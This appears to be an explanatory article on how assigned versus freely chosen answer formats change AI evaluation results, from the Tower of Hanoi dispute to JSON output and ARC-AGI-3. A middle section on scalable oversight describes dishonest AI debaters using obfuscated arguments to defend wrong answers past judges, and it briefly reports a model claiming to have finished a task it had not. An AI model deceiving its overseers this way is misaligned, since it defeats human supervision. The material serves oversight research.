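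Newer agents may get the right answer in an unfamiliar language but generate more text to reach it. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) consider coding agents very effective in many languages, but they found large and consistent differences in how much text the agents produced. They ran five models on 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and the less common OCaml. After adjusting for problem difficulty, they found that the agents used more tokens in the other three languages than in Python, with the largest increase in OCaml.

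Part of the extra cost came from programs that failed to compile, or convert into a form the computer could run. The agents also worked around the assigned language by writing a prototype in Python first. The tester had fixed only the language of the final program, so the agents could still choose which language to use while working out the solution.

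## The choice of how to break a problem into steps

Even when a tester specifies the tools and the language, a system can usually choose the steps it takes to reach an answer. Someone multiplying 48 by 25 can work digit by digit, or notice that 25 is a quarter of 100 and divide 4,800 by 4. Both methods give 1,200, so the answer doesn't show whether the person can work carefully through a long calculation or spot a shortcut. In 2025 a similar question about AI models led to a public dispute over a children's puzzle.

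### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The prompt gave the rules and asked for a complete list of moves. A simulator ran the moves and checked that each was legal and that the stack ended up on the right peg. The models had no tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and then fell to nearly zero. Stating the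 solution method in the prompt did not help.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the format was to blame, and asked for a program instead of a list.

| | Shojaee and colleagues | Lawsen |
|---|---|---|
| Required answer | Every move | A program that prints the moves |
| Puzzle size | Up to 12 disks in the revised version | 15 disks |
| Length | Limit of 64,000 tokens | Under 5,000 tokens used |
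| Attempts | 25 per model and size | Too few for a firm estimate |
| Result | Near zero beyond about 8 disks | "Very high accuracy" |

At about 10 tokens per move, a list for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, so no model could have finished it within Apple's limit. Lawsen also cites a replication in which a model stopped on purpose, with the stated reason "to avoid making this too long".

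These objections are sound for the largest puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues later removed, but they don't explain the failures at eight disks. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves, which take only about 2,550 tokens to list. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks, and none ran out. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows a typical failure by a small model, Qwen3-4B, on seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves and then put a disk on top of a smaller one. After about 40 more moves it reported that it had finished, although seven disks need at least 127 moves.

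### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it gets all s steps right with probability pˢ. Here is what that means for ten disks, with assumed accuracies that favour the list:

| Format | Steps | Accuracy per step | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of moves | 1,023 | 99.9% | 36% |
| Program | 20 lines | 99% | 82% |

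Each line of the program is ten times as likely to be wrong as a move in the list, yet the program succeeds more than twice as often. For lists to succeed as often as programs, the model would need 99.98% accuracy per move. If the model always wrote a program when free to choose, and the target use required programs and lists equally often, its choice gap would be 23 points.

Real error rates are less regular. A first error at around move 40 suggests that about 2.5% of moves go wrong. At that rate, a model would solve only 46% of five-disk puzzles, far fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved. Moves therefore probably go wrong more often in larger puzzles.

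*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the length of the move list separately from the size of the puzzle. Every puzzle had ten disks, but the models had to give only the first c moves, and shuffled disk labels prevented them from reciting a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, in a pattern that fitted small random errors accumulating.

Shojaee and colleagues had argued against one version of this explanation, in which errors from random sampling add up. They set DeepSeek-R1 to choose the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model without randomness can still make small mistakes that would add up in the same way.

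### Smaller steps

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, which should help if long lists are the problem. Each request started from the position the model had reached so far, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two models took turns, they had trouble even with four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

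Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had far more success in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning. It worked as follows:

1. Each request contained the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the position it would produce.
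2. The software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.
3. It kept asking until one answer had k more votes than any other, with k set to 3.
4. It passed the winning position on to the next request.

If the model is right with probability p and all its errors go to a single wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

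If the model has a p = 99.9% chance of getting each move right, its chance of getting all 1,048,575 right is practically zero without voting, 35% with a required lead of two votes, and 99.9% with a lead of three. These figures assume errors are independent, since voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong in both, although one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

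Voting alone does not explain why this worked and Gemini's attempt failed. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time without voting. The stated strategy and the single-move requests probably helped too, but the experiments used different models, so it is uncertain how much each factor contributed.

### Which ability each format measures

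The same puzzle can therefore test quite different abilities:

| Format | What the model must do | What it gets help with |
|---|---|---|
| Full list from the rules | Find a method, track the disks and avoid errors throughout | Nothing |
| Full list with the method given | Track the disks and avoid errors throughout | The method |
| One move per request, with voting | Apply the method to one position | The method, dividing the task, remembering the position and correcting errors |
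| Program | Know or find the method and write it as code | Carrying out the moves |

*LEAD* (2026) divides the work into smaller steps by requiring the position after every move as well. A tester can then tell a badly chosen move from a mistake about where the disks are.

Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must work by hand, since the teacher already knows the answer. They also point out that the models' training data probably contained programs for this puzzle, so a correct program may show only that a model remembers a famous solution. But a single mistake in hundreds of moves makes the whole list wrong, so a wrong list doesn't show that the model failed to understand the method.

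The best explanation of these results is that the models of early 2025 mostly knew the method but could not carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves. They wrote correct programs, and giving them the method did not improve their lists of moves. These models are now several generations old, so a limit of eight disks is weak evidence about current ones. The format still matters to a company that needs a model to follow a 200-step procedure without code, because a model that can write a correct program may still be unable to follow the steps itself.

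The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. Apple's team included river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve. They later removed these cases but noted that most models had already failed with three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

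### Tasks that need two abilities at once

In many tasks, an agent can avoid using a weak ability, for example by running a script instead of clicking. In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how models perform when a task requires both a strong and a weak ability. They wrote 100 prompts for each of seven abilities, such as reasoning and image recognition, and 100 for each of seven pairs of abilities. A model judge graded 17 models' answers, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 100.

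In 58 cases, a model's scores for the two separate abilities differed by more than 3 points. Its score on the combined tasks was lower than both in 38 of these cases. In the other 20 it fell between them, but closer to the weaker one. These are some examples:

| Model | Abilities | Weaker | Stronger | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reka Core | Images and reasoning | 56.9 | 68.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Coding and long documents | 69.6 | 76.5 | 66.0 |
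| Llama 3.1 405B | Tool use and coding | 47.9 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Reasoning and Spanish | 66.2 | 74.0 | 67.3 |

A combined score can fall below both separate scores because the model has to get both steps right. If a model reads a chart correctly 80% of the time and calculates correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will do both correctly only 72% of the time. The combined prompts may also have been harder, although Zhong and colleagues used the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts throughout.

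Their follow-up experiment is more direct evidence that the weaker ability matters most. They gave Claude 3 Haiku general instructions designed to improve one ability at a time. Instructions for working with images, its weaker ability, raised its image score by 3.7 points and its score on combined image and reasoning tasks by 4.6, even though its reasoning score fell slightly. Instructions for reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points, but its image score fell by 1.0 and its combined score by 3.5. The experiment covered only two models, both now old.

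Letting a model choose its own steps can completely hide a weakness at a step it skips. Suppose a model reads charts correctly 60% of the time and calculates correctly 95% of the time. If a report comes with its data file, the model can use the file instead of the chart and answer correctly 95% of the time. If the report is a scan with no data file, the model has to read the chart before calculating, and its accuracy falls to 57%. Evaluators who always supply the file would not detect this drop.

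### Advisers who choose which answer to defend

A simulator can check every move in a puzzle, but for many questions a person has to judge an argument without being able to check all of it. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced one approach, debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers. The judge is meant to reward the more truthful and useful debater, so the purpose differs from that of debates meant to change people's opinions.

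The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge. It also cites an earlier experiment with human advisers, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

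Most experiments assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also studied "open" consultancy, in which the adviser defends the answer it selects as correct. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The adviser, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the right answer to 88% of questions about an article that the judge could not see, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

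The judges were about equally convinced by the adviser's correct and incorrect choices. This can inflate a score. Suppose a judge accepts the adviser's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the tester assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the adviser chooses the answer and is right 84% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to 77%, although the judge still catches only one wrong answer in ten.

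Judges noticed the system's wrong answers far more often in open debate, where an opponent argued against the answer it had chosen, but they were also somewhat less likely to accept its right answers. If developers use the verdicts for training, a judge who accepts confident mistakes will reinforce them.

Kenton and colleagues assigned the adviser its answers rather than letting it choose, then selected the conversations in which the assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. Judges caught a smaller share of the wrong answers in this selection than in the full set, probably because questions the adviser gets wrong are harder than average. Assigned errors may therefore make a judge look better at catching mistakes than it would be in ordinary use.

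### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An adviser or debater can also choose how to divide an argument into smaller claims. This can help a judge when the full argument, in steps that a person can check, may be far too long to write out, because the debaters can follow one disputed claim down to a detail that the judge can settle. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report from tests with human debaters and judges that a dishonest debater can often make an "obfuscated argument", a breakdown in which nobody can find the mistake.

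A simple example uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors, but no fast method is known for finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that the huge number has no factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater disputes one of them, the dishonest debater can split that claim in the same way.

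Barnes and Christiano found similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. To build one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim and repeats the process. Eventually the debater either has a true answer or has assumed enough false claims to defend a wrong one.

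Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, a judge who checks ten will find the flaw only 1% of the time. The argument is 99.9% correct, like the list of moves above, and still leads to a false conclusion. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and dependent on every step.

### Prover-estimator debate

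Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make such breakdowns unprofitable in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The two systems, Alice and Bob, have different roles:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for the answer.
2. Alice divides the argument into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right. She earns points if she identifies the direction of an error, and Bob loses the same number.
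4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither system knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't tell which of these estimates is badly wrong, so she gains little by choosing any particular subclaim. If she knew which one was false, she could exploit Bob's estimate for it, but then the argument would not be obfuscated in the same way.

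The protocol guarantees that Bob can on average prevent a dishonest Alice from profiting, using computation comparable to hers. It also guarantees that an honest Alice can win if she can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

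For example, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, one error overturns it, and ρ is 10. The protocol saves the most work compared with checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. But the limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove on Bob's computation is proportional to q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round, so it is about 84 million times larger for ten subclaims than for two.

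A July 2026 revision corrected an error that the original definition of stability had caused in the main theorem. The result remains theoretical, because nobody has shown how often real questions have stable arguments that a model can find. An honest Alice with only an unstable argument can lose even though she is right, because the protocol cannot distinguish her argument from a dishonest one.

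## What is lost when the format is fixed

When a test assigns the format, a model may know the answer and still fail because of a word limit, a required layout or a missing tool. Similarly, an honest debater in prover-estimator debate can lose because her correct argument has the wrong form. The risk of failing a model that knows the answer is the main reason to let it choose the format, but the strength of that argument depends on who sets the format in the model's intended use.

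### The case for free formats

The argument runs as follows:

1. Users mostly leave the format open.
2. Choosing a good format is part of competence.
3. So the free-format score is the right one.

The first premise fits ordinary chat. Someone who asks why their sourdough came out flat seldom says how long the answer should be. The premise fits less well when the reader is another program. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes structured output as the default interface between language models and software. Structured output is text in a fixed layout that a program can read, such as JSON, where each piece of information has a labelled field. A shop that turns customers' emails into refund requests needs the order number in the right field every time.

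People also have to work in formats that others set. A bank's style guide may ban jokes and exclamation marks. Food law requires a label to list allergens, even if the rest of the label is well written. In a contract dispute, the opposing lawyer picks which clause to attack, so a system that argues well about clauses it chose itself may be little help. A clinic's computer may be unable to run code, so a model would have to do arithmetic in text.

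The second premise is true, but a good choice in one setting may be unavailable in another. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini competition mathematics problems and a function for submitting answers. When the function was optional, the model used it on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. When Fan forced the model to use it, the model wrote no working and scored 10%. Avoiding the function was sensible, and it benefits anyone who accepts plain-text answers. For a company whose software accepts only function calls made this way, the choice gap is 47 points.

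Models also sometimes choose a bad format, as GPT-4 did with its own film titles. Lee and colleagues found that the small model Nemotron 3 Nano, when free to choose its format for logic puzzles, filled in a table before working through the clues. Asking for JSON made it reason first, and its accuracy rose from 43% to about 50%. A free-format score combines skill at the task with skill at choosing a format and does not show how much each contributed.

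The conclusion therefore holds only if the target use leaves the format open, as in a campaign that can let AI persuaders write at full length and speed. The bank and the clinic need results from assigned formats, but those results are useful only if the formats match the restrictions the bank and the clinic will impose, since even a trivial restriction can change an answer a great deal.

### Banning commas

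Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven models 40 questions that called for explanations, advice or analysis. They then repeated each question with one of eight small restrictions, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". A model judge saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated from 1 to 10 how comprehensive each was. These are the results with GPT-4o as judge:

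| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Unrestricted answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −26% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −35% | 99% |
| OLMo 3 7B | −38% | 96% |
| Qwen3 30B | −38% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −48% | 100% |

Two other judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated three of the models and put them in the same order, with losses between 14% and 49%. Ten people with scientific or technical training rated the same three models and found losses of 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% for Qwen 2.5.

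Judges who see two answers side by side may prefer the longer one, so the researchers also listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and looked for them in the restricted versions. The restricted versions contained only about half of the claims, so the models were leaving out content as well as padding. When bullet points were banned, the answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims.

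Models banned from using commas or the word "the" could have included more in their answers. In one experiment, they first answered freely and then rewrote their answers to follow the ban. Llama 3.1 8B's rewritten answers kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the ban came with the question. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 59% and 13%. But the request to rewrite also told the models to stay comprehensive, which may explain some of the difference. Length is also only a rough guide to content.

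Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the loss to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which they think ties good answers to a few habitual templates. Under the same restrictions, versions of three models without this training had score changes ranging from −11% to +7%. Their scores also had less room to fall, because their unrestricted answers scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the trained versions.

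Hardly anyone needs an answer without commas, so these losses predict little about actual use. The researchers therefore tried four restrictions that a client or a law might impose:

| Restriction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −13% | −20% |
| No opening pleasantries | −18% | −40% |
| Cautious legal wording | −26% | −27% |
| Plain language | −33% | −50% |

Writing in plain language may require leaving things out, but avoiding the word "Certainly!" does not. A company with such a rule would get these poorer answers, so a test that includes the rule measures a real effect. But the company could easily miss the loss. Small wording bans appeared to lower the quality of Llama's answers by only 3.5% when the judge graded them one at a time, but by 23% when the same judge compared answers side by side. All seven models are small or old by the standards of late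 2026, and the newest ones may lose less.

### Answers in a required layout

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study from the company Appier and National Taiwan University, started a dispute about whether required layouts make models reason worse. The study gave five models arithmetic, word and tracking puzzles, and asked for answers in plain text or in one of three layouts, including JSON. For four of the models, it measured the share of school arithmetic problems solved, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

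| Model | Plain text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 87% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 75% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 65% | 49% |

Some of these failures had more to do with formatting than arithmetic. Tam and colleagues report that software couldn't read about 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on this test because of formatting errors. GPT-3.5's JSON was almost always readable, but its accuracy still fell by 27 points. On a word puzzle, a stricter JSON setting led GPT-3.5 to put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so it no longer worked the problem out first. Required formats sometimes helped on classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list.

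Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, published a rebuttal on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. He pointed out that the plain-text and JSON prompts differed in more than the layout. One JSON prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving the fields. Kurt wrote better prompts for Llama 3 8B and ran the three puzzles again:

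| Task | Plain text | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 77% | 78% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt concludes that structure improves performance. His evidence is weak, since a four-point lead on the 150 letter puzzles is only six puzzles. But his results do show that much of Llama's original loss came from the prompts. He also found that scores depended on how the answers were read. One set of recorded plain-text answers to the letter puzzles scored 35% when a program accepted only the exact requested wording, 57% when a second model extracted the answers, and 61% when the program accepted a few more variants, such as "e-S-S-E" for "ESSE".

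Losses were smaller in later tests with simple layouts. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions with JSON and three other layouts. The six models with downloadable weights lost between 1 and 7 points on average when prompted to use a layout. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained 1 to 3 points.

Fan nevertheless found a large loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the hardest competition problems with a much longer form. Lee and colleagues' layout had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's form included the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. To separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the extra demands, Fan also asked for the same contents in ordinary prose.

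| Model | Brief request | Same contents in prose | JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 54% | 34% |

Haiku lost accuracy largely because its longer answers hit a length limit. GPT-4o-mini still did much worse with four times the space, so the limit cannot explain its loss. Fan argues that producing the required format uses capacity that a model near the limit of its ability needs for the problem. If so, even strong models should lose accuracy on hard enough problems. The evidence for that is thin. On 133 problems from a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 fewer when it had to use JSON.

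Both studies avoided most of the loss by letting the model solve the problem first and fill in the form afterwards. This raised Haiku's accuracy from 54% to 82% in Fan's experiment. The shop that needs JSON can do the same, though it takes some extra time and text. A test that requires the reasoning and the form at once would then underestimate the accuracy the shop could get, because it fixes the format of the reasoning as well as that of the final answer.

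### Forced choices

Questionnaires restrict answers even further by listing the permitted ones. The Political Compass Test, which many researchers have used to measure the political opinions of language models, has 62 propositions and four possible responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed that models gave different answers when the prompt did not force them to pick an option. The answers also varied with how the prompt forced a choice, and changed again when the models could reply in their own words. People rarely give a chatbot four options when they discuss taxes with it, so forced answers are a poor guide to what it will tell them. Such answers may not reveal a hidden opinion either, since a model may not have a stable one.

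Listing the answers can also make a system look better than it is. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models could often pick the right option in popular tests without seeing the question. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and, on the remaining questions, can rule out two of the four options from their wording alone. It guesses between the other two and gets half of those questions right, for a total of 70%. Without the options it would score about 40%.

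One remedy is to remove the options, let the model write its answer, and have a second model compare that answer with the correct one. On questions from two difficult exams, the second model's grades matched human grades about as well as the human graders' grades matched each other, while multiple-choice scores matched human grades poorly. The method works only for questions with a definite answer, so it could not replace a political questionnaire.

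### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard test setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, which differs in what the model can remember between moves. These scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, and are quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

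OpenAI complained in July that the official ARC-AGI-3 setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise older material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

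ARC Prize now reports two results. Its standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these scores for the previous model at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
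|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored 60 points higher in the adapted setup than in the standard one at medium effort, and 36 points higher at maximum effort. More reasoning helped a great deal in the standard setup, possibly by letting the model write better notes or work out again what it had lost. It hardly helped in the adapted setup, where there was little left to gain. The adapted runs were also cheaper, costing about $17,000 at maximum effort compared with $26,000 for the standard runs.

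ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two setups "answer different evaluation questions". The 100% score is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn these games about as efficiently as people when its software preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, so this score is the better guide for people who use those products. The 70.3% score measures how well the model does when it has to rely on its own notes. This score is relevant to a company whose software connects to many developers' models in one simple way, and it allows a comparison under the same rules. But those rules do not suit every model equally, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view.

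GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score cannot show that it is better than a rival tested only in the standard setup. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports that its own setup raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company has an interest in that result, but the result suggests that much of the gap between models' scores on this test may come from their setups. François Chollet, who devised the test, told The Decoder that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue". He accepts different settings if they are available to all customers, were not developed for the test, and appear clearly in the results along with the cost.

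### Telling a weakness from an artefact

A low score in an assigned format may reveal a weakness that the system would avoid exposing if it chose the format, or it may be an artefact of the particular test. A tester can check whether the system still fails under several wordings and after practice with the format, and whether able humans fail too.

If a failure comes and goes with the wording, the format is probably not the cause. GPT-3.5 averaged 49% with a JSON schema, but its scores had a standard deviation of 12 points across prompts, compared with 3 for plain text. The losses in *One Token Away from Collapse* were more consistent. Almost every restriction, whether it banned a comma or a common word, shortened the answers' content, so an unlucky choice of restriction cannot explain the losses.

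Practice helps show whether a model fails because the format is unfamiliar or because it lacks the ability. Lee and colleagues gave models examples and descriptions of the layouts, but most of the loss remained, which suggests that the models were not merely confused about what to write. GPT-5.4 nano could plainly do the mathematics, since it solved 89% of problems in free text and nearly as many when the prompt asked for XML, another layout. When software also blocked any text that would break the layout, its accuracy fell to about 30%, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". This drop looks more like an artefact of the format. Practice has to be brief and use different problems from the test, because long training could teach the model an ability it lacked.

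Human results are informative only if people work under the same restriction. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but they remember their plans from one move to the next, so their success does not show that the standard setup is fair. In a closer comparison, a new person would take over each game after every move, with a list of past moves and the previous players' notes. If able people also did badly, the low scores would reflect the difficulty of passing on notes more than the difficulty of learning a game. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, a patient person with a pencil can write out the eight-disk solution, so the models' failures at that size are harder to blame on the format.

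A score that is an artefact of the format can still matter to a user who has to use that format. A company that must use strict XML would see GPT-5.4 nano score 30%, even though the model can do the mathematics, until the company changed its software or the model.

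## How to design tests that fix the format and stay representative

A company that will use only strict XML can test a model in strict XML. Most buyers need several formats, and the mix differs by buyer. A test for them needs one condition in which the system chooses the format, one condition for each format they use, and weights that reflect how often they use each format.

### A procedure

1. Name the target use and say who sets the format there.
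2. List the formats that occur in it and their shares. Records are the best source, such as a count of the documents that an office sent last year.
3. Draw a random sample of tasks from the same records.
4. Run the system on every task with the format left open, and note which format it used.
5. Run it again on the same tasks in each assigned format. Start each run afresh, and keep the tools, time limits and grading rules the same.
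6. Report the free-format score, the weighted average of the assigned-format scores, and the difference between them, which is the choice gap.

The tester should settle the list of formats and each format's share before seeing any scores. Otherwise the tester could easily raise or lower the result by adding a format in which the system does well or badly.

Take the insurer that needs messages, letters and claim forms in equal numbers. The candidate scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 when the tester assigns these formats, so its target score is 0.60. In the earlier example it had no skill at matching formats to tasks. Suppose now that it has a little, and passes 170 of 200 tasks in the free condition:

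| | Message | Letter | Form | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it chose this format | 160 | 30 | 10 | 200 |
| Passed | 146 | 20 | 4 | 170 |
| Pass rate when free | 0.913 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.850 |
| Pass rate when assigned | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.600 |

The choice gap is 0.25. If the candidate had passed each format at its assigned rate, it would have scored 0.825 in the free condition. So 0.225 of the gap comes from favouring easier formats and the other 0.025 from matching the format to the task. The insurer will lose the 0.225 when it sets the mix of formats itself. It could keep some of the 0.025 by letting the candidate choose between a message and a letter whenever the customer would accept either.

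### Experiments that combine choice and assignment

Running a free condition alongside assigned ones is an idea from social science, where the effects of media are hard to measure because people choose what they watch and read. Researchers who make everyone watch a political programme measure its effect partly on people who would never have tuned in. But if they let people choose, they can't separate the programme's effect from the differences between viewers and non-viewers.

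Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed doing both. A computer places each participant at random in one of three conditions: the treatment, a control condition, or a free choice between the two. Let T, C and S be the average outcomes in these conditions, and let α be the share of the free-choice group that picks the treatment. Then

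effect on people who would choose the treatment = (S − C)/α

effect on people who would not = (T − S)/(1 − α)

The top formula works because the free-choice group and the control group are alike on average, except that a share α of the free-choice group took the treatment. Any difference in the groups' average outcomes must come from the people who took it, so dividing that difference by α gives the average effect on those people.

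A software package for the method, *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, includes data from the original study, in which people rated the two candidates in the 2008 American presidential election. Democrats rated John McCain 27.1 on average in the treatment condition and 30.6 in the control condition. In the free-choice condition, 47 of 115 Democrats chose the treatment, and the average rating of McCain across all 115 was 26.5. From these figures, the formulas give an effect of about −10 points on those inclined to take the treatment and about +1 on the rest. Comparing those who chose the treatment with those who declined it would have given +2.3.

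These figures illustrate the arithmetic but don't establish any of the effects. The estimate of −10 has a standard error of 9.7, about twice that of the plain comparison between treatment and control, because dividing by a share of 0.41 enlarges the standard error along with the estimate.

With three options, the formulas no longer work. Suppose people can read Fox News, MSNBC or a cookery article. If researchers assign Fox to a random group, the average response combines the responses of people who prefer each of the three options. The free-choice group shows how people who prefer Fox respond to it, but that leaves one equation with two unknowns: how people who prefer MSNBC respond to Fox, and how people who prefer cookery do.

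de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the enemy*, dealt with this by asking all 7,298 participants at the start which of the three sources they would choose. The participants then answered unrelated questions, so that the first answer would have less influence on what they did next. A computer assigned half of them an article at random and let the other half choose. The political articles were about legalising marijuana, and the researchers had edited them to be nearly identical in length and framing apart from the side they took.

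In the free-choice half, people who chose to read Fox were 0.16 points more conservative about marijuana, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people who chose to read MSNBC. In the assigned half, reading Fox instead of MSNBC moved opinion by only about 0.035 among those who preferred Fox and 0.04 among those who preferred cookery. The effect among those who preferred MSNBC was smaller and could have been zero. Most of the 0.16 gap therefore came from differences between the people who chose each source, rather than from the effect of reading one article.

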